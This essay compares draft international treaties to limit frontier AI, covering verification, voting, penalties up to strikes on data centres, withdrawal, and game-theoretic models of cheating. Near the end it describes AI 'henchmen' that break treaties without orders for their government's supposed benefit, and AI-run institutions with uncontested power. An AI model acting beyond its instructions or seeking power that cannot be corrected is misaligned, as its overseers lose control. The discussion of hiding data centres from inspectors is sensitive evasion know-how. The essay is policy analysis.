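Scholefield and colleagues propose a "conditional" treaty under which companies could keep developing powerful models as long as the risk was acceptable. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test models, would set a computing threshold and examine models above it. If they judged a model too dangerous, the state concerned would have to pause the model's development. The treaty would ideally apply to military as well as civilian models.

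*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, proposes that allied governments jointly build AGI, meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. It describes the plan as tentative. Its draft treaty is modelled on Intelsat, which governments founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. Members could not train large models outside the project without its approval.

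| | Scher and colleagues | Scholefield and colleagues | Forethought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must join | The US and China, then as many states as possible | At least the US and China | The US and eight allies; China may join later |
| What is limited | Training above 10^24 FLOP, and some research | Models above a threshold that safety institutes set | Training above 10^27 FLOP outside the project |
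| Main checks | Chip registers, inspectors, intelligence, whistleblowers | Model audits, company reports, chip tracking, inspections | Oversight of members' large training runs |
| Who decides on a violation | A US–China council, by consensus | Not specified | Members, by two thirds of votes; the US has 52% |
| What follows | Extra monitoring, loss of chips, sanctions, force | A pause for the dangerous model; no penalty for the state | Loss of AI trade and other benefits |
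| How to leave | 12 months' notice, and surrender of AI chips | Not specified | Not specified |

Scholefield and colleagues list earlier proposals with training limits as low as 10^21 FLOP, a millionth of Forethought's. Drafters limit computing power because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training it. Whether a training run stays within the limit therefore doesn't establish whether the resulting model is dangerous.

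### What inspectors could check

Large-scale computing is the easiest part of AI development to verify, because frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips that come from a few suppliers and use a lot of electricity. Scholefield and colleagues rank four kinds of verification from most to least feasible: customs and financial records, remote sensing (such as satellite images of data centres), inspections, and monitoring devices built into the chips. The more feasible methods tend to reveal less. A customs record may show which country a chip went to, but not what its owner is using it for.

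Scher and colleagues would give inspectors continuous access to the chips at first, because they think current remote monitoring probably has security flaws. Inspectors could distinguish training from everyday use of a finished model partly because training, at least with 2025 methods, needs much faster connections between chips. Militarily sensitive data centres might get fewer visits and more automated monitoring. This could make the agreement easier for armed forces to accept, but other parties might consider it unfair.

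Confidence is lower in three areas:

- **Chips already in use.** Governments would have to find these as well as track new ones. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to suspect the other of hiding some.
- **The use of finished models.** Checking that nobody is using an existing model for dangerous research is much harder than checking whether somebody is training a new one. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought this mattered less, because models did not seem able to advance such research much. Models have become far more capable since then.
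- **Research.** Leading AI companies employ roughly 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to interview many of them. Intelligence agencies would probably notice a large secret project, but a handful of people working on a new approach with ordinary computers would be much harder to detect.

The limits on research are the treaty's hardest obligation to verify, but its durability depends on them because progress in research would undermine the computing limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations today would take only 10^22 in a little over four years, and the draft requires no approval below 10^22. They conclude that without limits on research, any tolerable system of verification would last only a few years.

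### Who would decide

Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a party that suspects another of a violation first asks for an explanation, which the other must give within five days. If that fails, the complaint goes to an Executive Council, whose only initial members are the United States and China. The council acts by consensus, and the draft does not stop an accused member from voting. Each country could therefore block a finding against itself or a short-notice inspection of a suspected site on its territory. The League of Nations, by contrast, did not count the parties' votes when it reported on a dispute under Article 15.

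The two governments could also disagree in good faith. Each would run its own intelligence operation, and a technical body would share everything it learned with both. But that body could only recommend how to resolve a dispute, not rule on it as the IAEA's board did with Iran.

MIRI's researchers have considered a different voting rule. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two of the institute's leaders, has a council made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. No member would have a veto, and a majority could order an inspection. This would make it easier to act against the United States or China, but might also make them less willing to join. Scher and colleagues defend the two-member council as reflecting which countries lead in AI.

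Under Forethought's voting rule, only the United States could block a penalty against itself on its own. Enforcement needs two thirds of the votes, which members hold in proportion to their investment, and the United States would hold 52 per cent. To punish another country, it would need more support, and the other founding members' combined 15 per cent would be just enough.

Forethought relies on physical safeguards to restrain the United States. Half of the project's data centres would be in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to switches to shut the centres down. If technically possible, the project would also encrypt its models and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use them unless two thirds of the founders agreed.

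The draft treaty by Scholefield and colleagues leaves more unsettled, with no procedure for deciding whether a state has broken it or for resolving a disagreement between safety institutes. An institute may get full access only to models developed in its own country, so the best evidence about an American model might come from an American agency, and other governments would have to trust its results. When Scholefield and colleagues wrote, China had no official safety institute, though five Chinese organisations did similar work between them.

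### From sanctions to force

If the Executive Council in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty finds a violation, it can require closer monitoring, make the violator give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions". These include cyberattacks on AI projects, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres.

A party could also take Protective Actions without the council's approval if it had credible evidence that someone was trying to build superintelligence in breach of the treaty. Force is supposed to be a last resort, so except in an emergency the party should first try measures such as trade restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and when it would stop, and it could not use the attack to take territory or change a government. The other parties would promise not to retaliate.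 The council would review the attack afterwards, again by consensus.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues makes it easier for the United States or China to attack the other's data centres than to get a formal finding against it. They explicitly allow force because they think deterrence is essential, and they hope that written conditions will prevent abuse. They cite the 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites as a precedent and rely on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, though many international lawyers would dispute that this right allows an attack on a threat that might be years away.

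Another provision makes force easier to justify by treating any unauthorised development beyond the draft's limits as an attempt to create superintelligence, whatever the developer intended. A training run slightly above the limit could therefore be grounds for a Protective Action. The main safeguard is that any response must be necessary and proportionate.

A proposal for multi-sovereign deterrence matches penalties more closely to the seriousness of the violation. An international organisation would control most of the computing power used for frontier AI. It would cut a state off from the most advanced models after a minor violation, and from all advanced models after a more serious one. After the most serious violations, it would reduce the state's access to computing power. Harsher penalties would need more votes.

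A minority of member states, perhaps 30 per cent, could also vote to switch off chips remotely, and states with the military means could attack a data centre as a last resort. The low voting threshold would make it hard for a group of states to shield a violator, but it would also make it easier for a group of rivals to stop lawful work. The milder penalties would work only if the United States and China had already handed over most of their computing power.

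### Leaving the treaty

Scher and colleagues' draft lets a party leave because of "extraordinary events", as the NPT does. The party must give 12 months' notice and use that time to remove or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. Other states could still take Protective Actions against it after it left. A government that leaves to build superintelligence has little reason to give up its chips first, so this requirement depends on the threat of force. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters.

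Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal if NATO's members and China sign the treaty but some weaker AI powers do not. If one of those outsiders acquired enough chips to train a model at the treaty's limit and started building a data centre, the signatories would want to be free of the limit before the outsider could catch up. Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. Only about a quarter of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study had a shorter notice period.

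The case for four months holds only if the signatories cannot predict or prevent the outsider's expansion. If no outsider had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause. Finke would also set the treaty's term at five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the treaty for two years or end it.

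The twelve-month notice period gives the other parties time to make sure that a departing state cannot build dangerous AI, while the four-month period helps signatories stay ahead of a state that never joined. But under the four-month period, a signatory could begin building on the day it gave notice and finish at about the time its obligations ended, leaving the others only four months to respond.

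The drafts by Forethought and by Scholefield and colleagues include no withdrawal clause, so under the Vienna Convention's default rule a party might have no right to leave. Forethought's arrangement is temporary, though, because governments would have to replace it within five years of achieving AGI or in 2045, whichever came first.

### A small violation by a strong state

None of the three drafts deals well with a minor or disputed violation by one of the most powerful parties. Suppose inspectors approve an American or Chinese training run of just under 10^24 FLOP, but the company uses 1.2 × 10^24. Its government says the company miscounted. This could well be true, because developers would submit only an estimate before training began, and the rules for counting operations are complicated.

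If the government admits the excess and stops the run, Scher and colleagues' draft works reasonably well, because the technical body can decide whether the run may resume. If the government denies the violation, it can block the council. The other power could then do nothing, impose its own sanctions, or claim a right to use force over an excess of 20 per cent. The draft does not specify which penalties apply to which violations, or how long they should last. The technical body can exempt activities it considers safe, such as medical AI, but the draft has no escape clause for a government under pressure at home.

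In Forethought's project, the allies could not outvote the United States. They could shut down data centres, but this would interrupt work they were paying for and expected to profit from. The draft does not specify whether one government could shut them down alone.

Under Scholefield and colleagues' treaty, the other parties would have to rely on the general law of treaties, and slightly exceeding a limit might not count as a material breach. They could still complain publicly. Finke, who assumes that signatories cannot shut down one another's AI development, expects reputation to be the main reason great powers comply. But a violation damages a government's reputation only if others believe it happened, and in this case they might reasonably disagree about whether it did.

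## Whether an AI treaty would survive a violation

The draft treaties provide for penalties up to military strikes, but a penalty deters a state only if that state expects others to impose it. In April 2026, people who agree that superintelligence would be dangerous began to argue about whether any government would impose these penalties.

### The dispute over law and force

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI, wrote *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) after somebody threw a petrol bomb at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He argued that private violence could not stop AI, because other researchers and companies would carry on, and that only a rule that applied everywhere could work. Under his proposal, governments would gather specialised AI chips into a limited number of data centres and allow their use only under international supervision. If a state built an unsupervised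 data centre and diplomacy failed, other states would destroy it with conventional weapons.

Yudkowsky wants this threat to be so predictable that nobody has to carry it out. The hardest case he considers is North Korea, which he says has about 50 nuclear bombs. He thinks the other powers should tell North Korea plainly that they would destroy such a data centre because they feared for their lives, and he doubts that it would respond with a nuclear attack. He cites nuclear non-proliferation as a precedent, which some people in the 1940s thought would require a world dictatorship.

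Critics answered that international law mostly restrains states that have little wish to break it. North Korea joined the NPT and built a bomb anyway, and Russia invaded Ukraine despite promising in 1994 to respect its borders. The nuclear powers avoided war because each expected to lose, whereas a government that built superintelligence first might expect to win. Chips are easier to hide than uranium enrichment, and better algorithms keep reducing the number needed. If careful states obeyed a treaty while others secretly broke it, as the Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty could be worse than having no treaty.

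Defenders of a treaty reply that North Korea took 21 years to go from joining the NPT to testing a weapon, and that a similar delay in AI would be valuable. They add that few governments saw the invasion of Ukraine as a threat to human survival, so their caution there is a poor guide to how they would respond to superintelligence. But a separate deal with the United States froze North Korea's plutonium programme for eight of those 21 years, so the first argument gives the NPT too much credit. The second argument is stronger, but it means enforcement would depend on what leaders believe about AI. *Only Politics Can Prevent Extinction*, another response to Yudkowsky, asks how governments would adopt such a law without a political movement behind it.

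Chatham House sees obstacles to an AI treaty that arise before enforcement. The United States can regulate its own companies without a treaty, and China cannot accept outsiders examining confidential models and training methods. Governments also disagree about basic facts, so they would keep disputing whether anyone had complied. Chatham House thinks lasting rules may come only after a crisis, when inaction is clearly worse than cooperation.

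Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that an early agreement might also fail to last because governments are still discovering how much AI matters, and their priorities change each time they do. A bargain over deepfakes or jobs may look foolish to leaders who later see AI as a military asset. Leicht therefore prefers narrow agreements that respond to a particular event, like the Washington Naval Treaty and the 2015 Iran deal. These illustrate well how governments reach agreement, but they are poor models for making one last, because Japan ended the naval treaty and the United States left the Iran deal within three years.

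These arguments reflect five disagreements: how fast a violator would gain an advantage, whether that advantage would be decisive, whether the winner would suffer too, whether other states would see the violation, and whether anyone would punish a nuclear power.

### When a violator might win outright

The basic repeated game assumes that a violator stops gaining once the others discover it. That may be wrong for AI. Let q be the chance that the violator gains a decisive lead before discovery, meaning one that the others cannot take away, and let W be its payoff in each later year if it does. If it fails, it gets P, as before. Compliance then pays when:

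R ≥ T(1 − d^k) + d^k[qW + (1 − q)P]

The left side is a complying state's yearly payoff. The right side is a violator's discounted average yearly payoff, which combines T until discovery with a gamble between W and P afterwards. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, W = 10, d = 0.9 and discovery after one year, the condition becomes 3 ≥ 1.4 + 8.1q. A state therefore does better by violating than by complying once q exceeds about 20 per cent.

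The table gives the highest q at which compliance still pays. These numbers, like the others in this model, are illustrative.

| Time to discovery | W = 5 | W = 10 | W = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 49% | 22% | 4% |
| 1 year | 44% | 20% | 4% |
| 3 years | 31% | 14% | 3% |
| 6 years | 6% | 3% | 0.5% |

Discovering a violation after three months instead of a year barely raises the limit. Faster detection helps mainly by lowering q, because it gives the violator less time to get ahead. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, likewise judge an agreement's stability by how much breaking it first improves a state's chance of winning the race. They note that if verification were almost immediate, a violator might have only hours to complete a decisive move.

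Heavier penalties also help. With W = 10 and discovery after a year, if sanctions lowered P from 1 to −9, compliance would be the better choice until q reached 62 per cent. But sanctions would affect only a violator that failed to gain a decisive lead.

The result reverses if W is negative, as it would be if nobody could control the superintelligence and it harmed its maker too. A violator that is more likely to succeed then has more reason to comply. For example, suppose discovery takes seven years, so that cheating is slightly better than complying when q is zero. If W is −10, complying becomes better once q exceeds about 2 per cent.

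Most governments would be unsure which case they were in. Suppose a decisive lead is worth 10 a year if the AI stays under control and −10 if it does not. A government that sees a 25 per cent chance of losing control would value the lead at 5. At 45 per cent it would value the lead at 1, no more than it would get if it were caught. Evidence of danger could therefore strengthen a treaty more than extra inspectors would, as long as leaders believed it. The critics are right that governments act on the payoffs they perceive, and a leader confident of controlling superintelligence would still be tempted to break the treaty.

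The AI Futures Project, a research group, has estimated q for its Plan A scenario, in which the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, then pause frontier development in 2035 and resume it in 2040. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A as an arms control deal. The AI Futures Project puts the chance that a secret project would win at under 10 per cent and concludes that the attempt would not be worthwhile. In the model, a 10 per cent chance is low enough unless W exceeds about 19.

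A commenter on the group's blog objected that China might sign the treaty and cheat simply to slow the United States down. In the model, this would raise T, the payoff from cheating while the other side complies. If T were 15, the highest safe value of q, a project's chance of winning, would fall from 20 to 7 per cent, so a project with a 10 per cent chance could be tempting.

### Why a pause may become harder to keep

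*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and one that is six months behind. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly by picking up the leader's discoveries, so its progress slows as it gets close. If it cheated from the first day, it would need 12 months to catch up. But both countries double their computing power every six months during the pause, so a secret programme started after one year of compliance would need only 8.6 months, and one started after two years would need 5.7, even though neither country's AI had improved in the meantime.

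The less time there is to respond to cheating, the more monitoring it takes to deter it. Each country will pay for monitoring only up to what it gains by avoiding a race. In Gan's main example, monitoring becomes too expensive after about 19 months. At half the cost, cooperation could last nearly 32 months. At the original cost, it could last about 25 months if both countries also committed to the same verified safety research. All of these periods are shorter than Plan A's five-year pause.

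Rivals of similar strength have less time. A follower six months behind the leader, but with as much computing power, would catch up in 4.4 months, which is too fast for an agreement to begin in the main example.

Gan chose the countries' payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, so these dates are not forecasts. But the mechanism is plausible, and it is a good argument for limiting the growth of computing power as well as its use. Better algorithms could still shorten the time available.

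Gan also assumes that a country suffers a serious loss as soon as its rival overtakes it. In the model, a follower that cheats throughout a 36-month pause overtakes the leader, but the leader still reaches the most advanced stage first after it resumes work. This violation is not decisive if all that matters is who reaches that stage first, but it may be if a temporary lead is enough to disable the other side's computers or weapons.

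In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman makes a broader objection to Plan A that a realist would share. Monitoring can help establish whether a state has broken a rule, but it cannot give the state a reason to keep accepting the rule as technology, leaders and relative power change.

### Whether other states would notice

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examine how small a data centre must be to escape detection. Satellites can usually identify an unconcealed site with at least 10,000 chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100, because it needs unusually large cooling equipment for its size. In one test, software that classified satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts, roughly the power a 10,000-chip site uses, but missed every smaller one in the sample. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling as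 a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 chips fits inside a 12-metre container.

Deliberate concealment makes detection harder. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the largest would be hard to hide. Researchers have traced the owners of 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips in Koopmanschap and Barten's figures. The two expect that further work could trace many of the rest but still leave around a million unaccounted for.

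Scher and colleagues' draft treaty sets a limit of 10^24 operations, which 1,000 H100s running at full speed could exceed in about twelve days. Doing so would violate the treaty but gain the violator little, because frontier models already use far more. A hidden site of 100,000 chips could exceed Forethought's limit of 10^27 operations in about four months. Inspectors are therefore likely to miss some small violations but have a better chance of finding the dangerous ones, unless new methods make small sites dangerous too.

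Unusual hiding places add little to the risk that a state evades an AI treaty. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that a state could in principle hide 100,000 chips under the sea, but that other ways of evading a treaty would be much easier. Other countries might notice the underwater data centers being built or maintained.

Koopmanschap and Barten consider new chips easier to track than existing ones. Each year without a treaty therefore adds to the stock of chips that inspectors would later have to find.

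### Who would punish a nuclear power

The simplest punishment for violating an arms treaty is for the other side to rearm, but Gan's model suggests that this threat may fail for AI. With risks calibrated to the AI Futures Project's scenario, a full race has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, compared with about 2 per cent after a 36-month pause. A leader that caught its rival cheating would do better to remain paused than to restart the race, and a rival that knew this would have little to fear. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of the pause, once safety research has made a race less dangerous.

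Fear of superintelligence therefore discourages a state from cheating, but it also weakens the other side's threat to race in response. Penalties such as trade restrictions or cutting off chip supplies avoid this problem because they don't involve building more dangerous AI.

MIRI admits that states with their own chips might abandon the treaty and join the race if they doubted they could stop a secret project. It cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how the world deals with states that pursue dangerous technology. Both are discouraging, since North Korea now has nuclear weapons and inspectors cannot enter most of Iran's nuclear sites.

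Past crises also give little reason to expect an attack on American or Chinese data centres. NATO's members refused to fight Russia over Ukraine, and the United States decided against bombing North Korea's reactor in 1994, before North Korea had tested a weapon. Yudkowsky could fairly answer that none of those governments feared for everyone's lives. But to deter a violator, its rivals would have to convince it before the crisis began that they were that frightened.

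NIPP (2026), an American defence policy institute, expects China to accept an agreement's benefits but use its power to block enforcement, as the institute says China has done with trade agreements. The United States has also escaped enforcement in trade, by disabling the WTO's Appellate Body. Either country could block enforcement of an AI treaty. Scher and colleagues concede that the agreement they propose would give up the American lead in AI and might leak sensitive information, so an American president who suspected China of cheating would have strong reasons to leave.

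### Three kinds of violation

The four explanations make different predictions depending on who breaks the treaty and how openly.

| Explanation | Small state | Leading state, ambiguous | Leading state, open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | The leading states stop it or ignore it, and the treaty continues | The treaty continues while both leading states still want it | The treaty ends or loses its effect |
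| Enforcement | The treaty survives if others detect the violation and cut off chips quickly | Suspicion grows until inspectors settle the facts | The treaty fails unless the penalty outweighs the lead |
| Flexibility | Help and a deadline bring the state back | Clearer rules and a timetable settle most cases | The treaty survives only if the breach is temporary and the violator accepts a price |
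| Habit, staff and norms | A firm response strengthens the rule | Staff keep investigating, and a denial still acknowledges the rule | A new treaty has little support to fall back on |

A violation by a small state is the least dangerous kind. None of the explanations implies that it would end the treaty, unless the state gained a decisive lead. The state would need chips that the leading states and their allies can withhold, and its existing stock would wear out. The greater danger is that a leading state might secretly move its research to a small state, as MIRI warns. Other governments would then have to decide which of the two states was responsible for the violation.

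The explanations differ most about an ambiguous violation by the United States or China. The closest precedents are the radar at Krasnoyarsk, which the ABM Treaty survived, and Russia's 9M729 missile, which helped end the INF Treaty. A disputed training run would be more like the missile if the evidence were inside a secret data centre, and more like the radar if inspectors already had access and the extra computing had produced nothing dangerous.

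If one leading state openly violated the treaty, the treaty would probably stop constraining the other within months, whether or not it remained legally in force. No state in an arms treaty between two rivals has kept accepting strict limits while the other openly built what the treaty banned. A treaty might survive if the violator was responding to a domestic emergency, stopped soon and let inspectors confirm that it had stopped. It might also survive if the other state thought racing was worse than being cheated, but the treaty would then have little to do with that state's restraint.

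### What drafters could change

**Vetoes.** The United States and China are unlikely to join a treaty that lets others order penalties against them. They might accept one that let them veto penalties but not inspections or published findings. The OPCW's staff can already name those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria without the Security Council's approval. A published finding would make it harder for a violator to pass off a breach as a misunderstanding, though it would not force anyone to act. Drafters could also make agreed penalties continue until both countries voted to lift them.

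**Graded responses.** A treaty needs a small penalty for a small breach, so that the other side has an option between complaining and threatening force. If a company exceeded a computing limit by 20 per cent, its government might have to close the data centre for a fixed period and accept extra inspections. Short penalties deter only when detection is quick and the violator has not already gained a lasting lead. An escape clause would be risky for limits on training large models, because a country could gain such a lead while using it, but could work for obligations such as reporting deadlines.

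Organisations with large staffs tend to last longer, so governments could hire and train inspectors before the treaty's main limits took effect, and let them practise on declared sites. If a violation came early, the inspectors would already know the data centres and have records to compare. They could not stop a leading state from leaving, but they could help distinguish honest mistakes from cheating.

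**Number of parties.** If either leading power left, the treaty would no longer be useful, even with a hundred other members. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands would also matter a great deal, because their companies dominate parts of the chip supply chain. A treaty could start with the leading powers and these three countries, then admit others without letting them block decisions. Small states would have more reason to join if membership gave them access to supervised computing power, as MIRI proposes.

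Leicht suggests drafting narrow, modular measures now, for leaders to use when a crisis makes them willing to act. Dividing an agreement into separate parts could also make it more durable. If a dispute ended the limits on training, a separate agreement on tracking chips might continue and make those limits easier to restore.

### AI systems that follow treaties

States will increasingly carry out their policies through AI agents, which act on instructions with little supervision. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes that governments build agents that obey instructions except where an action would break a chosen treaty. For example, an agent planning a military operation would refuse to attack computer networks that the treaty protected.

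The article's main concern is AI "henchmen", its term for agents that are loyal to a government but not to its legal commitments. Such an agent might break a treaty without orders because it judged that doing so would help its government. Other countries could not easily tell this from a deliberate violation by the government. An agent would also be less likely than a human official to object, leak the story or fear prosecution. The article cites experiments in which people found it easier to get machines than other people to cheat for them.

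The managerial view holds that many violations are unplanned. Treaty-following AI agents could prevent many violations of this sort, and a state that used such agents would find it easier to show good faith. They might also reduce the need for intrusive inspections, since other countries would check how an agent was designed instead of watching everything it did.

The proposal does much less about deliberate cheating. A government could show inspectors its treaty-following agents and run others in secret, or retrain the approved ones after the inspectors left. Other states would still have to find hidden computers and confirm which system was running on them. Agents might also interpret an ambiguous rule in their own government's favour, so the parties would need a common test or a court to settle differences. The article treats technical feasibility, interpretation and states' legal responsibility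 for their agents as problems to solve. Treaty-following AI is best seen as an addition to verification, because other states would need verification to trust it.

### Could AI make institutions last?

*AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that AGI would make it technically feasible to build institutions that last for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years.

The argument has three steps. First, digital systems could store an institution's goals in many places without copying errors. One of the article's examples of such a goal is enforcing a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction. Second, AI systems could do all the work that now depends on human staff, whose aims may differ from the institution's. If the AI systems' goals began to drift, the institution could consult fresh copies of the original system, test its AI workers often or take a majority vote among many of them. Third, an institution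 with uncontested economic and military power could prevent anyone else from overthrowing it.

Unlike the staff of today's secretariats, an AI staff would not retire or forget why the rules existed, and it would not depend on governments for funding if it controlled its own resources. It could preserve a treaty's effect on behaviour as well as its legal existence.

But somebody must first work out how to make AI systems reliably pursue the intended goals, and a large majority of the world's economic and military powers must agree to create the institution and give it the means to defend itself. An early treaty on frontier AI would need to survive before either condition was met, and a ban strict enough to prevent AGI would also rule out the systems that were supposed to preserve the ban.

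The last step also depends more on power than on habit or norms, because the institution survives by being stronger than any state that might violate its rules. Governments that refuse to let an international council order an inspection seem unlikely to give an institution that much control. They would also have good reason to hesitate, because, as *AGI and Lock-in* warns, such an institution could threaten humanity's future if its founders chose poor or inflexible values that later generations might have no way to correct.
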